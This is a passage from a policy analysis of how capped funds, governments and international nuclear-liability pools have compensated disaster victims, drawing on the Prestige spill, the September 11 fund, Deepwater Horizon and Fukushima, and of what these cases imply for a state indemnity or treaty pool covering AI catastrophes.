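Spanish victims could claim from the economy ministry instead of the fund, and the ministry had a state-owned insurer assess damaged property and lost business, according to Consorseguros' *Environmental liability*. Once the ministry had paid them, the government had to recover the money itself. France agreed that its own claim would be paid last, which let the fund pay private claimants in France 30% of their losses instead of 15%.

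Spain's Supreme Court fixed the amounts in December 2018, sixteen years after the spill. After corrections, it awarded €1,439 million, of which €885 million was for pollution damage and €554 million for purely environmental and moral damage, which the fund doesn't cover. The award benefited governments as well as 269 companies, communities and individuals. In April 2019 the fund paid nearly all its remaining money into a Spanish court. The final rate was 15.22%, very close to the director's first recommendation.

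The rate combined 2.57% from the shipowner's money and 12.65% from the fund's. These percentages imply that the fund allowed for about €1.18 billion of claims, more than the pollution damage in the Spanish judgment. If the environmental and moral damages had also qualified, the combined rate would have dropped to about 10%. When the total is fixed, each new kind of loss that a scheme accepts reduces payments to people who already qualify.

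The Spanish judgment also made the insurer liable for up to $1 billion, the limit of its policy. The insurer refused to pay more than the €22.8 million because its contract reimbursed the shipowner only after the owner had paid the victims. English courts upheld this "pay to be paid" rule, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *Prestige oil spill aftermath continues to linger* (2023). The dispute reached the UK Supreme Court. In June 2026, insurers argued there that Spain owed them compensation for obtaining an €855 million judgment in breach of an arbitration agreement, according to Dourou's *Insurers Say Spain Owes Damages Over €855M Oil Spill Case* (2026).

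Spain, France and the fund also sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had inspected the tanker and approved its condition. A US appeals court rejected Spain's claim in 2012 because there was not enough evidence that the bureau had been reckless. In February 2025 a French court dismissed the claims by France and the fund because they had sued too late, and both appealed.

In 2003, governments agreed to raise the limit on compensation for later spills by creating a Supplementary Fund. Up to $1 billion is now available, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). At mid-2026 exchange rates, that would cover about 74% of claims as large as those from the *Prestige*. Membership is optional, and only 33 states belong, compared with 122 in the older fund, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. As of August 2025, no spill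 had required money from the Supplementary Fund.

### Dividing $1.02 trillion

In the example indemnity's worst disaster, victims lose $5 trillion and share $1.02 trillion. Proration, which gives everyone the same fraction, pays 20.4 cents per dollar. To compare it with other rules, suppose the losses consist of:

- $800 billion for 800,000 people with injuries, at $1 million each
- $200 billion for 200,000 people who will fall ill later, also at $1 million each
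- $4 trillion for 40,000 businesses, at $100 million each

These numbers are invented, and a real disaster would have a much wider range of claims.

| Rule | Injured person receives | Person who falls ill later receives | Business receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fractions, with a reserve for late claims | $204,000 | $204,000 | $20.4 million |
| Equal fractions, no reserve | $212,500 | nothing | $21.25 million |
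| Injury and illness first, with a reserve | $1 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| A maximum of about $981,000 per claimant | $981,000 | $981,000 | $981,000 |
| First come, first served, if businesses file first | nothing | nothing | $100 million for 10,200 businesses, nothing for the rest |

The reserve takes little from the other claimants. Under equal fractions, it sets aside $40.8 billion, which reduces an injured person's payment by $8,500 and gives each late claimant $204,000. The right size is hard to guess. If 400,000 people fell ill instead of 200,000, each would get $102,000. If nobody fell ill, the court could distribute the reserve to the other claimants, though it might have to wait decades to be sure.

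Paying injury claims first moves nearly $800 billion from businesses to people. The usual justification is that a company can insure its property and spread its losses among shareholders, while an injured person may never work again. But a small clinic may have no other cover, and no business has any for nuclear accidents, because US property policies exclude them. The result also depends heavily on how much injury there is. If injuries and illnesses made up $2 trillion of the same $5 trillion, injured people would get 51 cents per dollar and businesses would get nothing.

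A court could compromise by setting aside $800 billion for injury and illness. Those claimants would receive 80 cents per dollar claimed, and businesses would receive 5.5 cents, or $5.5 million each in the example. A maximum payment per claimant protects people with small claims without requiring anyone to classify losses, but a company with fifty subsidiaries might try to collect the maximum for each one. Paying claims in the order they arrive needs no planning but has little else to recommend it. This is roughly what happens when victims sue a company that is running out of money.

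Another approach is to follow France, which agreed to be paid after its citizens. If governments and insurers held half of the $5 trillion in claims and agreed to be paid last, everyone else would receive 40.8 cents per dollar claimed. Governments might accept this, but insurers that had already paid their customers would probably want a share unless the law put them last from the beginning.

A 15% limit on early payments would release $153 billion. Spread over all claims, that would pay about 3 cents per dollar claimed, or $30,600 for a person with a $1 million injury, which might not cover the first months of hospital treatment. If all of it went to the 800,000 people with known injuries, each would get about $191,000. An AI law should specify who receives the early money and let the court raise the limit as claims become clearer. Otherwise, businesses with well-documented losses and experienced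 lawyers could take most of the early money while injured people were still in the hospital.

### What happens to the unpaid part of a claim

The terrorism program's $100 billion cap limits what insurers and the Treasury pay on insurance policies. The nuclear cap goes further and limits the liability of those who caused the accident. If victims collect 20% of their losses, nobody owes them the rest, including the utility and the company that built the reactor, because the cap covers everyone who may be liable. The *Prestige* claimants could try to collect more from the insurer and the inspectors, though the attempts have taken more than twenty years.

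An AI law would have to choose between these approaches. Suppose the developer still had $300 billion after the $5 trillion disaster, an invented figure that only a very rich company could match. If victims could collect all of it, their recovery would rise from 20.4 to 26.4 cents per dollar of losses. Without the state's money, the choice would matter far more to them, because they would get 6.4 cents if the developer remained liable and 0.4 cents if it didn't. If the developer had only $1 billion left, the liability ceiling would make almost no difference to what victims received.

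Solomon, Whipple and Okrent (1978) surveyed other large technologies in which a catastrophe could create liabilities far above the available insurance and assets. They argued that victims' compensation would be limited in practice even if the law set no limit. One of them worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for an industry that benefited from the Act, but the argument is sound for a high liability cap, which takes little from victims. It doesn't justify a cap well below what the responsible company could pay.

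The district judge objected that everyone uses the electricity, but those who live near the plant bear the loss from an accident. The objection would be stronger for AI, since victims might live in countries that benefited little from the technology and had no say in the law. The best reply is that victims get quick payment in exchange, without having to prove fault, from a fund that doesn't depend on the developer's survival. In the example indemnity, $1 trillion of state money would be a good trade for an uncertain claim on $300 billion. The nuclear Act now offers victims a better exchange in most respects than it did in 1957. The guaranteed federal money is gone, but the fund has grown from about $560 million to more than $16 billion, and in 1966 Congress added a rule that spares victims of a serious accident from proving fault.

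A state could also pay up to its ceiling and let victims sue the developer for the rest, so that developers still have a reason to prevent the largest disasters. AI developers have already raised enormous sums without a limit on their liability, which weakens the objection they would probably make, that unlimited liability drives away investors. Nuclear companies made the same objection to Congress in the 1950s, but they had not yet built an industry.

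## September 11, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima: paying beyond the limit

Disaster victims sometimes receive far more than a liability limit or an insurance policy would give them, as Spanish victims of the *Prestige* oil spill did. After September 11, US taxpayers paid victims whom the airlines' insurance could not have covered. BP paid hundreds of times the legal cap on damages after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant had unlimited liability, but it needed state support because its required cover was tiny compared with the damage. If governments nearly always step in, the ceiling on an AI indemnity is a poor guide to what the state would pay.

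### The September 11 fund

Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, a new law limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance. Congress feared that lawsuits would destroy the airlines, so it created a federal compensation fund as an alternative for victims. The airlines' liability stayed within the limit, while the government paid victims through the fund, with no maximum in total or per person.

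The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran the fund as its special master. He based each award on the victim's lost earnings and suffering, then subtracted life insurance and certain other payments. Anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue over the attacks, except to sue people who had knowingly taken part. In *Final Report*, Feinberg, Biros and colleagues report that the fund paid $7.049 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 injured people. Families received more than $2 million on average and injured people nearly $400,000. Running the fund cost only about $87 million, or 1.2% of the awards, partly because Feinberg and his firm worked for free.

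About 97% of the bereaved families took part in the fund. Feinberg and his staff saw this as a sign of success, and they worked hard to help people claim, holding 3,962 hearings. But the law that created the fund had also made suing much less attractive. A family that sued faced years of delay, and the airline's liability was capped at its insurance coverage.

The fund stopped taking claims in December 2003. Many people who had worked in the debris or lived nearby became ill later, and Congress reopened the fund for them in 2011, this time with a limit. The table draws on *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* (Szymendera, 2024) and on later statistics from the fund (VCF, 2026).

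| Stage | Limit on the total | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Original fund, 2001 | none | $7.05 billion |
| Reopened fund, 2011 | $2.775 billion | |
| First extension, 2015 | $7.375 billion | about $5.2 billion from 2011 to May 2019 |
| Second extension, 2019 | none | $18.56 billion from 2011 to August 2026 |

The fund's limit stayed the same, but claims grew, partly because officials made more people eligible. In 2012 the administrator of a related health program added more than 60 types of cancer to its list of covered conditions, which allowed people with those cancers to claim from the fund.

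By February 2019 the 9/11 victim fund was running out of money, and its special master cut pending payouts by half and future ones by 70%, according to Firehouse's *9/11 Victim Fund Cost Estimated at over $10B*. The maximum award for pain and suffering from cancer was $250,000, so the cuts would have reduced it to $125,000 for pending claims and $75,000 for future ones.

These cuts lasted only a few months. In July the House voted 402 to 12 to remove the limit, as Voteview's *116th Congress > House > Vote 473* (2019) records, and the bill soon became law. It provides whatever money the fund needs until 2092 and exempts the cost from budget rules that normally require Congress to offset new spending, according to LegiScan's *US HB1327*. Congress named the law after three responders who had died, including Luis Alvarez, who had testified to a House committee a few weeks before his death.

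The cost of removing the limit was hard to predict. CBO's *H.R. 1327, Never Forget the Heroes* (2019) estimated that the bill would add $10.2 billion to spending through 2029. Together with money the fund already had, that would pay for about $11.6 billion of awards over the decade. The fund exceeded that amount with three years of the decade left, awarding roughly $13.4 billion between May 2019 and August 2026. CBO expected about 18,000 successful new claims by 2029. The number of claims filed since the reopening has risen from about 47,000 to more than 112,000, though some of these will fail. About 410,000 people had been directly exposed to the dust and debris, so the estimate depended heavily on how many of them would fall ill and apply.

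In 2011 Congress set a limit of $2.775 billion for the reopened September 11 fund, which has now awarded almost seven times as much. An AI indemnity would face the same problem after an engineered disease or a chemical release.

### BP and the $75 million cap

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, and more than 200 million gallons of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. US law made the operator of an offshore well pay for the whole cleanup but capped its liability for other damage at $75 million. Congress had set that figure in 1990, and nobody had adjusted it for inflation.

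Under pressure from President Obama's administration, BP agreed in June to set aside $20 billion in an account (Associated Press, 2010). It would pay in $5 billion a year for four years and back the promise with $20 billion of its US assets. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, BP also agreed not to use the cap to avoid liability, and the account was "neither a floor nor a ceiling on liability".

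Feinberg ran the claims process for individuals and businesses. His decisions bound BP, but claimants who disagreed with them could still go to court.

BP gave up less than it appears by waiving the liability cap. The cap did not apply if an operator had been grossly negligent or if breaking a federal safety rule had caused the spill, and a federal judge found BP grossly negligent in 2014. BP would probably have lost its protection anyway, so the main benefit of the waiver was that victims did not have to wait years for the ruling.

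BP also paid for losses that the law didn't cover. It gave Louisiana and Florida $68 million for testing and marketing seafood, because shoppers had stopped trusting fish from the Gulf. It agreed to provide another $100 million for rig workers who had lost their jobs when the government suspended deepwater drilling, Insurance Journal reported.

BP estimated early on that the spill would cost it about $41 billion, including cleanup and penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*. The cost eventually passed $65 billion. BP survived, as Obama had wanted. When he announced the fund, he called BP "a strong and viable company" and said it was in everyone's interest that it remain so.

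#### If the well had belonged to a smaller company

Most companies could not have made BP's promise. Operators of offshore wells had to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the size of the worst possible spill. A federal trust fund, financed mostly by a tax on oil, could add at most $1 billion per spill.

If a company worth $1 billion had caused the same disaster and lost the protection of the cap, everything it owned plus the trust fund's maximum payment would have provided $2 billion for cleanup and damages combined, about 5% of BP's early estimate. Unless Congress had voted more money, fishing crews and hotels along the coast would have gone largely unpaid.

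At a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 111-679, Part 3*), one speaker accepted that BP would pay all legitimate claims but still called the law "a broken system". The Oil Commission, which investigated the spill for the president, warned that a future polluter might have neither the means nor the inclination to pay for losses such as the fall in seafood sales. But raising the cap might have driven smaller operators out of the business because insurers had too little capacity to cover them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Disaster*.

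After a $50 billion AI disaster, Alphabet or Microsoft could probably pay for the damage itself, as BP did after the Gulf oil spill, but a young developer would be closer to the $1 billion company.

### Fukushima: unlimited liability with limited cover

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable without limit and without proof of fault, but it required the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover for the site in advance. Private nuclear insurance excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so that money came from an indemnity contract with the government.

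The law had an exemption for exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government did not accept that it applied. TEPCO therefore owed far more than it could pay. If it had gone bankrupt, victims would have competed with its lenders and bondholders for payment. The company also had to keep supplying electricity to Tokyo and cooling the damaged reactors.

Japan's parliament created a state-backed compensation body later that year. The money moves in several steps:

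1. The government gives the body special bonds, which pay no interest and which the body cannot sell.
2. When TEPCO needs money for victims, the body exchanges some of the bonds for cash from the treasury.
3. The body passes the cash to TEPCO as a grant. Because it isn't a loan, it doesn't add to the debts on TEPCO's balance sheet.
4. TEPCO pays the victims.
5. Japan's nuclear operators pay the body a yearly contribution, and TEPCO pays an extra one when its finances allow.
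6. The body sends this money to the treasury until it has repaid the bonds.

TEPCO's competitors are therefore helping to pay for an accident they didn't cause, and they pass at least part of the cost on to their customers. Taxpayers pay the interest on what the treasury borrows in the meantime and some of the cost of storing contaminated soil. They also bear the risk that the repayments will stop. The state put another ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in 2012 and took control of the company.

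The government has raised the limit on the special bonds several times. In December 2023 it estimated the total cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion. A little over ¥9 trillion of this was for compensation, and most of the rest was for decontamination and dismantling the reactors. The total, spread over several decades, equals about 4% of Japan's annual GDP and is almost 200 times the cover TEPCO had to arrange.

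A similar arrangement could make an AI payout look almost free to taxpayers. Suppose the US government advanced $1 trillion and AI developers repaid it without interest over 30 years, at about $33 billion a year. If the government borrowed the money at 5%, those repayments would be worth only about $512 billion on the day of the payout, so taxpayers would bear nearly half the cost. Japan could borrow at a much lower rate in 2011. It could also count on electricity companies still having customers in 30 years, which is a much riskier assumption to make about AI developers.

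### Who received extra money and who didn't

Extra payment was more likely in these cases because the public could see who the victims were, and some of them, like Alvarez, became well known. The payers could also afford it. The two September 11 funds together have awarded $25.6 billion, a small cost for the US government at less than 0.1% of one year's GDP. BP's costs were large for a company, but it could spread them over many years.

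Governments were also involved in the events. Many of the people who became ill after September 11 had done rescue and cleanup work for public agencies. US officials had approved BP's drilling, and Japan's government had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Such involvement exposes a government to blame, and paying victims is one way to respond to that blame.

But these conditions didn't always lead to payment. Congress created no comparable fund for the victims of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the 1998 attacks on US embassies in Africa or the 2000 attack on the USS Cole. Cost can't explain this, because paying the September 11 average of $2 million to the family of each of the 168 people killed in Oklahoma City would have cost about $336 million.

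Feinberg and colleagues found none of the usual explanations for the fund convincing. They pointed out that Congress could have protected the airlines without creating a fund, and they saw no good reason to give $2 million to a family bereaved by a foreign terrorist and nothing comparable to one bereaved by an American. They justified the fund instead as "a unified community response to a unique and unprecedented historical tragedy". That may be right as history, but it doesn't help predict whether Congress would pay after an AI disaster. The airlines' situation is a better guide, because if Congress limited AI developers' liability after a disaster to save them, it would be under strong pressure to give victims something in exchange.

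Some victims of earlier attacks did get money much later. In 2015 Congress set up a fund for people who had won US court judgments against states that sponsor terrorism. It has paid more than $10 billion, including the $2.825 billion announced for 2026, according to JNS's *Justice Dept announces $2.8 billion for victims of state-sponsored terror* (2026). Claimants whose cases don't concern September 11 had received 24% of their compensatory damages, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Compensation for 9/11 Victims and Their Families*. Victims of a purely domestic attack, such as the Oklahoma City bombing, can't use the fund.

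COVID-19 is the most important counterexample for AI because it shows that a government can spend enormous sums after a disaster without compensating people for the deaths it caused. Most of the US relief money replaced lost income and kept businesses and public services running. For a death, the federal government offered families up to $9,000 toward the funeral. At the average paid per death after September 11, compensating the families of a million people would have cost $2 trillion. A government might treat an AI-enabled pandemic differently, because the public could blame a company or an attacker.

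Foreign victims have even less reason to expect voluntary help, as Iceland's refusal to repay British and Dutch savers showed.

### Can a government refuse to pay?

Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to refuse relief after a major disaster or to let a critical industry fail. Trout and colleagues repeat the argument in their blueprint for AI insurance, writing that the government's implicit commitment to step in "cannot credibly be disavowed" in advance.

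This claim is probably true of relief in general, but it doesn't specify an amount, and relief can mean anything from a funeral grant to a $2 million award. It also rests mainly on cases where governments stepped in. The bombings of the 1990s show that governments can leave sympathetic victims without comparable compensation for decades, even when paying them would cost little.

The amount determines how much an explicit promise adds to the state's costs. In the example indemnity, expected losses above the developers' $20 billion are about $1.28 billion a year, including losses above the ceiling. The table assumes that without a promise the state would pay a fixed share of those losses. The last column assumes that the ceiling fails and the state pays the same share of losses above it.

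| Share the state would pay anyway | Expected cost with no promise | With the indemnity, if the ceiling holds | With the indemnity, if the ceiling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | zero | $0.88 billion | $0.88 billion |
| 50% | $0.64 billion | $0.88 billion | $1.08 billion |
| 100% | $1.28 billion | $0.88 billion | $1.28 billion |

If the state would pay half the losses even without a promise, the promise adds $0.24 billion a year if the state keeps to the ceiling and $0.44 billion if it pays beyond it. Both are much less than the $0.88 billion that a budget office would report, because budget offices compare a bill with current law, which contains no promise to pay for an AI disaster. CBO made the same kind of comparison for the September 11 fund in 2019. It assumed that awards would stay reduced without a new law, though Congress was already moving to restore them.

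If the state would otherwise pay more than about 69% of the losses, a firm ceiling would save it money. That is a strong argument for an explicit scheme, but only if politicians would respect the ceiling. The reopened September 11 fund had a legal limit, which Congress raised once and then abolished. In the middle row of the table, a failed ceiling would raise the state's largest payout from $1 trillion to $2.99 trillion.

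### What a written promise adds

Opponents of an explicit scheme could reply that it would make the state pay for losses it otherwise wouldn't cover. Victims with a legal right to payment can sue for it instead of having to lobby for relief. Courts may also read the promise broadly, as happened with DuPont's indemnity, which was held to cover cleanup costs under a law passed 40 years later. Once a program exists, the people it serves can also press for more. After the September 11 fund reopened, members of Congress petitioned for cancer to be covered, officials added it, and the extra claims helped use up the money.

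Feinberg and colleagues opposed even a standing fund for future terrorist attacks. They thought Congress should study the options in advance but pass a law only if another attack affected the country as deeply as September 11 had. Waiting would let Congress choose whom to help once it knew what had happened, but Congress would have to write the rules in a crisis. If it paid only after disasters that shocked the whole country, victims of a smaller AI disaster might also get nothing.

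The type of loss probably matters more than whether Congress acts before or after the disaster. The September 11 fund paid for death and physical injury, but not for damaged buildings, lost business or mental illness. The example indemnity covers every valid claim, including claims by companies.

Suppose that injury and illness make up a fifth of the loss in each of the three disasters, as in the earlier breakdown of the largest one. Suppose also that, without an indemnity, the state would compensate those victims in full and leave businesses to collect the developers' $20 billion. The state would then pay $10 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion, depending on the disaster, for an expected cost of $0.30 billion a year. The indemnity costs $0.88 billion a year, so it adds $0.58 billion to what the state would spend anyway. After the two smaller disasters, the extra money would go mostly to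 businesses.

Trout's partial answer is that a predictable federal backstop made private companies in the nuclear and terrorism programs willing to take on more of the risk. This can reduce what taxpayers owe, as it did with commercial reactors. If AI developers raised their own share from $20 billion to $50 billion, the state would owe nothing after the most likely disaster in the example, and its expected cost would fall from $0.88 billion to $0.55 billion a year.

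A legislature could also limit the state's promise to death, injury and illness. On the assumptions above, this narrower promise would add almost nothing to what the state would pay anyway, and injured people would know their rights before the disaster. Businesses would have to buy insurance or sue the developer. Many would still ask the government for help afterwards, and it might well agree if enough of them were close to bankruptcy.

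## The nuclear conventions: how states share a loss

Some governments have promised to help pay for nuclear accidents in each other's countries, under two separate arrangements. Much of western Europe uses the Paris and Brussels conventions, while the United States, Japan, India and nine other countries belong to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC). A similar treaty for AI could help victims outside the developer's home country, as well as small states that could never pay for the example indemnity alone.

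### Three layers in Europe

The Paris convention makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without proof of fault, and the Brussels convention adds public money. Governments agreed to raise the amounts in 2004, but the changes took effect only on January 1, 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). The table is based on the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party* (2004), which 13 governments signed.

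| Layer | Running total | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| First | at least €700 million | the operator, usually through insurance |
| Second | €1.2 billion | the country where the plant is |
| Third | €1.5 billion | all members together |

A country can make its operators pay for more than the first layer. Britain is raising its operators' liability from £140 million to €1.2 billion over several years, according to the UK government's *Ratification of the UK's nuclear third party liability regime* (2022), so operators will eventually cover the second layer too.

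Members divide the €300 million in the third layer by a formula:

contribution = €300 million × (0.35 × share of members' GDP + 0.65 × share of members' reactor power)

A country with 20% of the members' GDP and 60% of their reactor power would pay 46% of the layer, or €138 million. One with 3% of the GDP and no reactors would pay about €3.2 million. The formula counts a reactor's heat output but not how safely the operator runs it. When another country joins, the third layer grows, so more money is available for victims and existing members pay about as much as before.

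Members must contribute once compensation reaches €1.2 billion, even if the operator still has money. If an AI treaty copied this rule, foreign taxpayers could pay while a rich developer kept most of its assets.

### The worldwide fund

The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (CSC, 1998) provides compensation in two layers. The country where the accident happens must make at least 300 million special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) available, or roughly £320 million. If that isn't enough, all members contribute to an international fund.

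Each member owes 300 SDRs for every megawatt of its reactors' heat output. The members then add another 10% to the total and divide that part according to their UN rates of assessment, which set each country's share of the UN budget. No country's share of the total can exceed its UN rate plus 8 percentage points, except that of the country where the accident happens. The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* explains that this cap keeps countries with many reactors from paying an excessive share while membership is small. The cap loosens as countries with more reactors join.

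The US Energy Department calculated the American contribution for a group of six members in the Federal Register's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation* (2014). The last column adds an invented country with no reactors and a UN rate of 0.5%.

| Step | United States | Country with no reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor heat output | 307,000 megawatts | none |
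| Charge for reactors, at $462 per megawatt | $141.8 million | zero |
| Share of the extra 10% ($20.8 million) | $12.5 million | $0.28 million |
| Contribution before the cap | $154.3 million | $0.28 million |
| Cap, as a share of the $228.7 million total | 30%, or $68.6 million | 8.5%, or $19.4 million |
| Amount owed | $68.6 million | $0.28 million |

The cap cuts the US bill by more than half, and no other member makes up the difference. If all 30 countries with nuclear power in 2014 had joined, the cap would have been too high to reduce the US bill, and the United States would have owed about $155 million.

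The two members without reactors, Benin and Montenegro, together owe 3,756 SDRs, or about £4,000, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026). In January 2026 the members agreed to excuse all countries without reactors from paying, in the hope that more would join. The change takes effect only after every member has ratified it. In July the European Commission proposed that Lithuania and Poland take part in the convention, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026).

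Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened, who can also claim from the other half. This protects them if domestic claims use up everything else. The reservation does not apply if the host country has promised at least 600 million SDRs of its own for all victims, without discrimination.

### How the United States passes on its bill

Congress didn't want taxpayers to pay for accidents at foreign plants. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the Price-Anderson system covers the US contribution after an accident at home, but American companies that supply nuclear plants with equipment, fuel or services must pay the contribution after an accident abroad. They can pay within 60 days or spread the cost over five yearly payments with interest. A company that refuses may owe a penalty of up to twice its share.

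Congress justified the charge by arguing that the CSC makes the plant's operator alone liable, which protects these suppliers from potentially unlimited lawsuits abroad.

The law gave the Energy Department until December 2010 to write a formula for dividing the U.S. contribution among nuclear suppliers. The department proposed two options in December 2014. One would weight each product by how likely it was to contribute to an accident, and the other would charge suppliers according to the part of the nuclear industry they served. There appears to be no final rule. If a foreign accident required a contribution now, the United States would owe the money without a settled way to collect it from suppliers. A levy on AI developers could fail in the same way if the law left the formula for later.

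### Whether members would pay

Neither pool holds money in advance. After an accident, the country whose courts handle the claims asks the others to pay. Nobody had called on the CSC fund by July 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Installations (Compensation for Nuclear Damage) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, a record of a British parliamentary debate. No accident in a Brussels country has reached the shared layer either. In 2026 members were still discussing how to tell when the first two layers had run out, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues*.

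A member that refused to pay would face little immediate pressure. Under the Brussels convention, the countries involved would have to negotiate for six months, hold a meeting, and wait another three months before any of them could go to a tribunal. The CSC lets members opt out of its dispute settlement procedures. Britain planned to do so, as several others had, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025).

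Members would probably pay anyway, because the sums are small. Britain estimates the whole CSC fund at about £120 million per accident and its own share at £6.6 million. Even a government that reliably pays that share might refuse to pay £6.6 billion. The estimated cost of Fukushima was roughly a thousand times the CSC fund, and all three Brussels layers together would have covered only about 1% of it.

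Many countries with reactors are also missing from the pools. China, Russia, South Korea and Ukraine, where the Chernobyl accident happened, belong to neither. France is in the Brussels pool but not the CSC. Britain, which joined the CSC in January 2026, is the only country in both.

### What an AI treaty could measure

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers the layered nuclear system as a possible model for AI harm that crosses borders. Private insurers would pay first, then national funds, then a group of states. Tran doesn't propose a specific design, because the political obstacles to a binding agreement are large.

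In a formula for AI, the closest equivalent to reactor power is computing power, since governments can count chips and measure the electricity that data centers use. But a data center may run models developed in another country, and a more efficient model can do the same damage with fewer chips. A formula based on developers' revenue would put more of the cost on countries that profit from AI, although companies can shift revenue between countries and a free model earns little. A formula based on use would charge the countries that benefit from AI, even if they have no control over how safely developers build it.

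Suppose, using invented figures, that three members with a combined GDP of $60 trillion agree to provide $500 billion after a disaster. They divide 90% of it by one measure, either revenue, computing power or use, and the other 10% by GDP. The developer state has 80% of the revenue, 60% of the computing power, 40% of the use and 50% of the GDP. The data-center state has 25% of the computing power, 5% each of the use and GDP, and no developers. The user state has the rest.

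| Measure | Developer state pays | Data-center state pays | User state pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | $385 billion | $2.5 billion | $112.5 billion |
| Computing power | $295 billion | $115 billion | $90 billion |
| Use | $205 billion | $25 billion | $270 billion |

Revenue seems the fairest basis for dividing contributions among states, because the developer state can regulate its companies and recover its contribution from them. Tran warns that publicly backed compensation could leave the losses with the public and the profits with companies. That objection would be especially strong in a country that had no AI companies but still had to contribute.

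However, a revenue formula brings in little foreign money. If a company in the developer state caused the disaster, only $115 billion of the $500 billion would come from other countries. The developer state could have promised the other $385 billion without a treaty. If the disaster began in the user state instead, a 30% cap, like the one that applies to the United States under the CSC, would cut the developer state's payment to $150 billion and the pool to $265 billion.

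### Who would join and who could claim

Like nuclear suppliers before them, AI developers might want a treaty because it could replace lawsuits in dozens of countries with one court and one limit on liability. Countries that mostly use AI rather than develop it would gain access to compensation, but their citizens might lose the right to sue at home.

Choosing a court would be harder for AI than for a reactor, which has a fixed location. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may be clearly liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Making the local company solely liable, as the conventions do with a plant's operator, could leave victims with claims against a firm that can't pay. For catastrophes, it would make more sense to hold the developer of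 the underlying model liable and send claims to the courts of its home country. Foreign victims would then need a guarantee of equal treatment.

China and the United States would be the most important members and probably the hardest to bring together. Tran expects their rivalry to create mistrust and give each a reason to leave the cost of its accidents with other countries. They might form separate pools with their allies. The nuclear treaties also developed separately. Until the late 1980s, the Paris convention had no link to the Vienna convention, the other main liability treaty, so an accident in a Paris country didn't automatically create liability for damage in a Vienna country. A country that used both American and Chinese models might have to join both AI pools to protect its citizens.

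Victims in non-member countries can't claim from the shared money in either nuclear pool. The CSC lets the country where the accident happened decide whether its own layer of compensation covers them. A strict exclusion would be harsher for AI, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm people in countries that had never dealt with the developer. But if the pool paid victims in member and non-member countries equally, governments would have less reason to join and contribute.

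Letting countries without large AI developers join for free, as the CSC's 2026 amendment would do for countries without reactors, would solve much of this problem. Some governments still wouldn't join, but an AI pool could reserve some money for deaths and injuries in their countries. Reserving 5% of a $500 billion pool would set aside $25 billion. This reserve would resemble the no-fault program for COVID-19 vaccine injuries that Tran describes. The World Health Organization and its partners set up that program, and it covered people even in conflict zones and countries with weak legal systems.

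### How large the pool would have to be

Under the example indemnity, victims are fully compensated after the $50 billion or $500 billion disaster if the state can pay. After the $5 trillion disaster, they receive 20.4 cents per dollar of loss. The table shows how much a pool would add if every victim received the same fraction of their loss and the pool's members had a combined GDP of $60 trillion.

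| Money from the pool | Victims receive per dollar of loss | Extra for a $1 million injury | Cost to members, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 million, about the size of the CSC fund | 20.4 cents | $32 | 0.0003% |
| $350 million, about the size of the third Brussels layer | 20.4 cents | $70 | 0.0006% |
| $500 billion | 30.4 cents | $100,000 | 0.8% |
| $3.98 trillion | 100 cents | $796,000 | 6.6% |

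Even the largest pool would cost its members a smaller share of GDP than governments worldwide spent on COVID-19, but few governments would promise that much to foreigners in advance.

A $500 billion pool would help most if the developer's home country were small. After the $500 billion disaster, a state with a GDP of $500 billion would owe $480 billion under the example indemnity. If it paid $17 billion, or 3.4% of its GDP, the pool could cover the remaining $463 billion. Other members would surely want a say in how that state regulated its developers. Tran reports that the nuclear treaties caused similar disputes over whether careful countries should pay for mismanagement elsewhere.

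Pooling also works badly when every member suffers at once. Suppose ten states each promise $50 billion. If a disaster hits only one of them, it receives $500 billion, including $450 billion from the others. If a defect in a model they all use causes equal damage in all ten, each pays in $50 billion and gets $50 billion back, so none receives any outside help. To be useful after such a disaster, the pool would need members that relied on different models, which might mean including both the United States and China.
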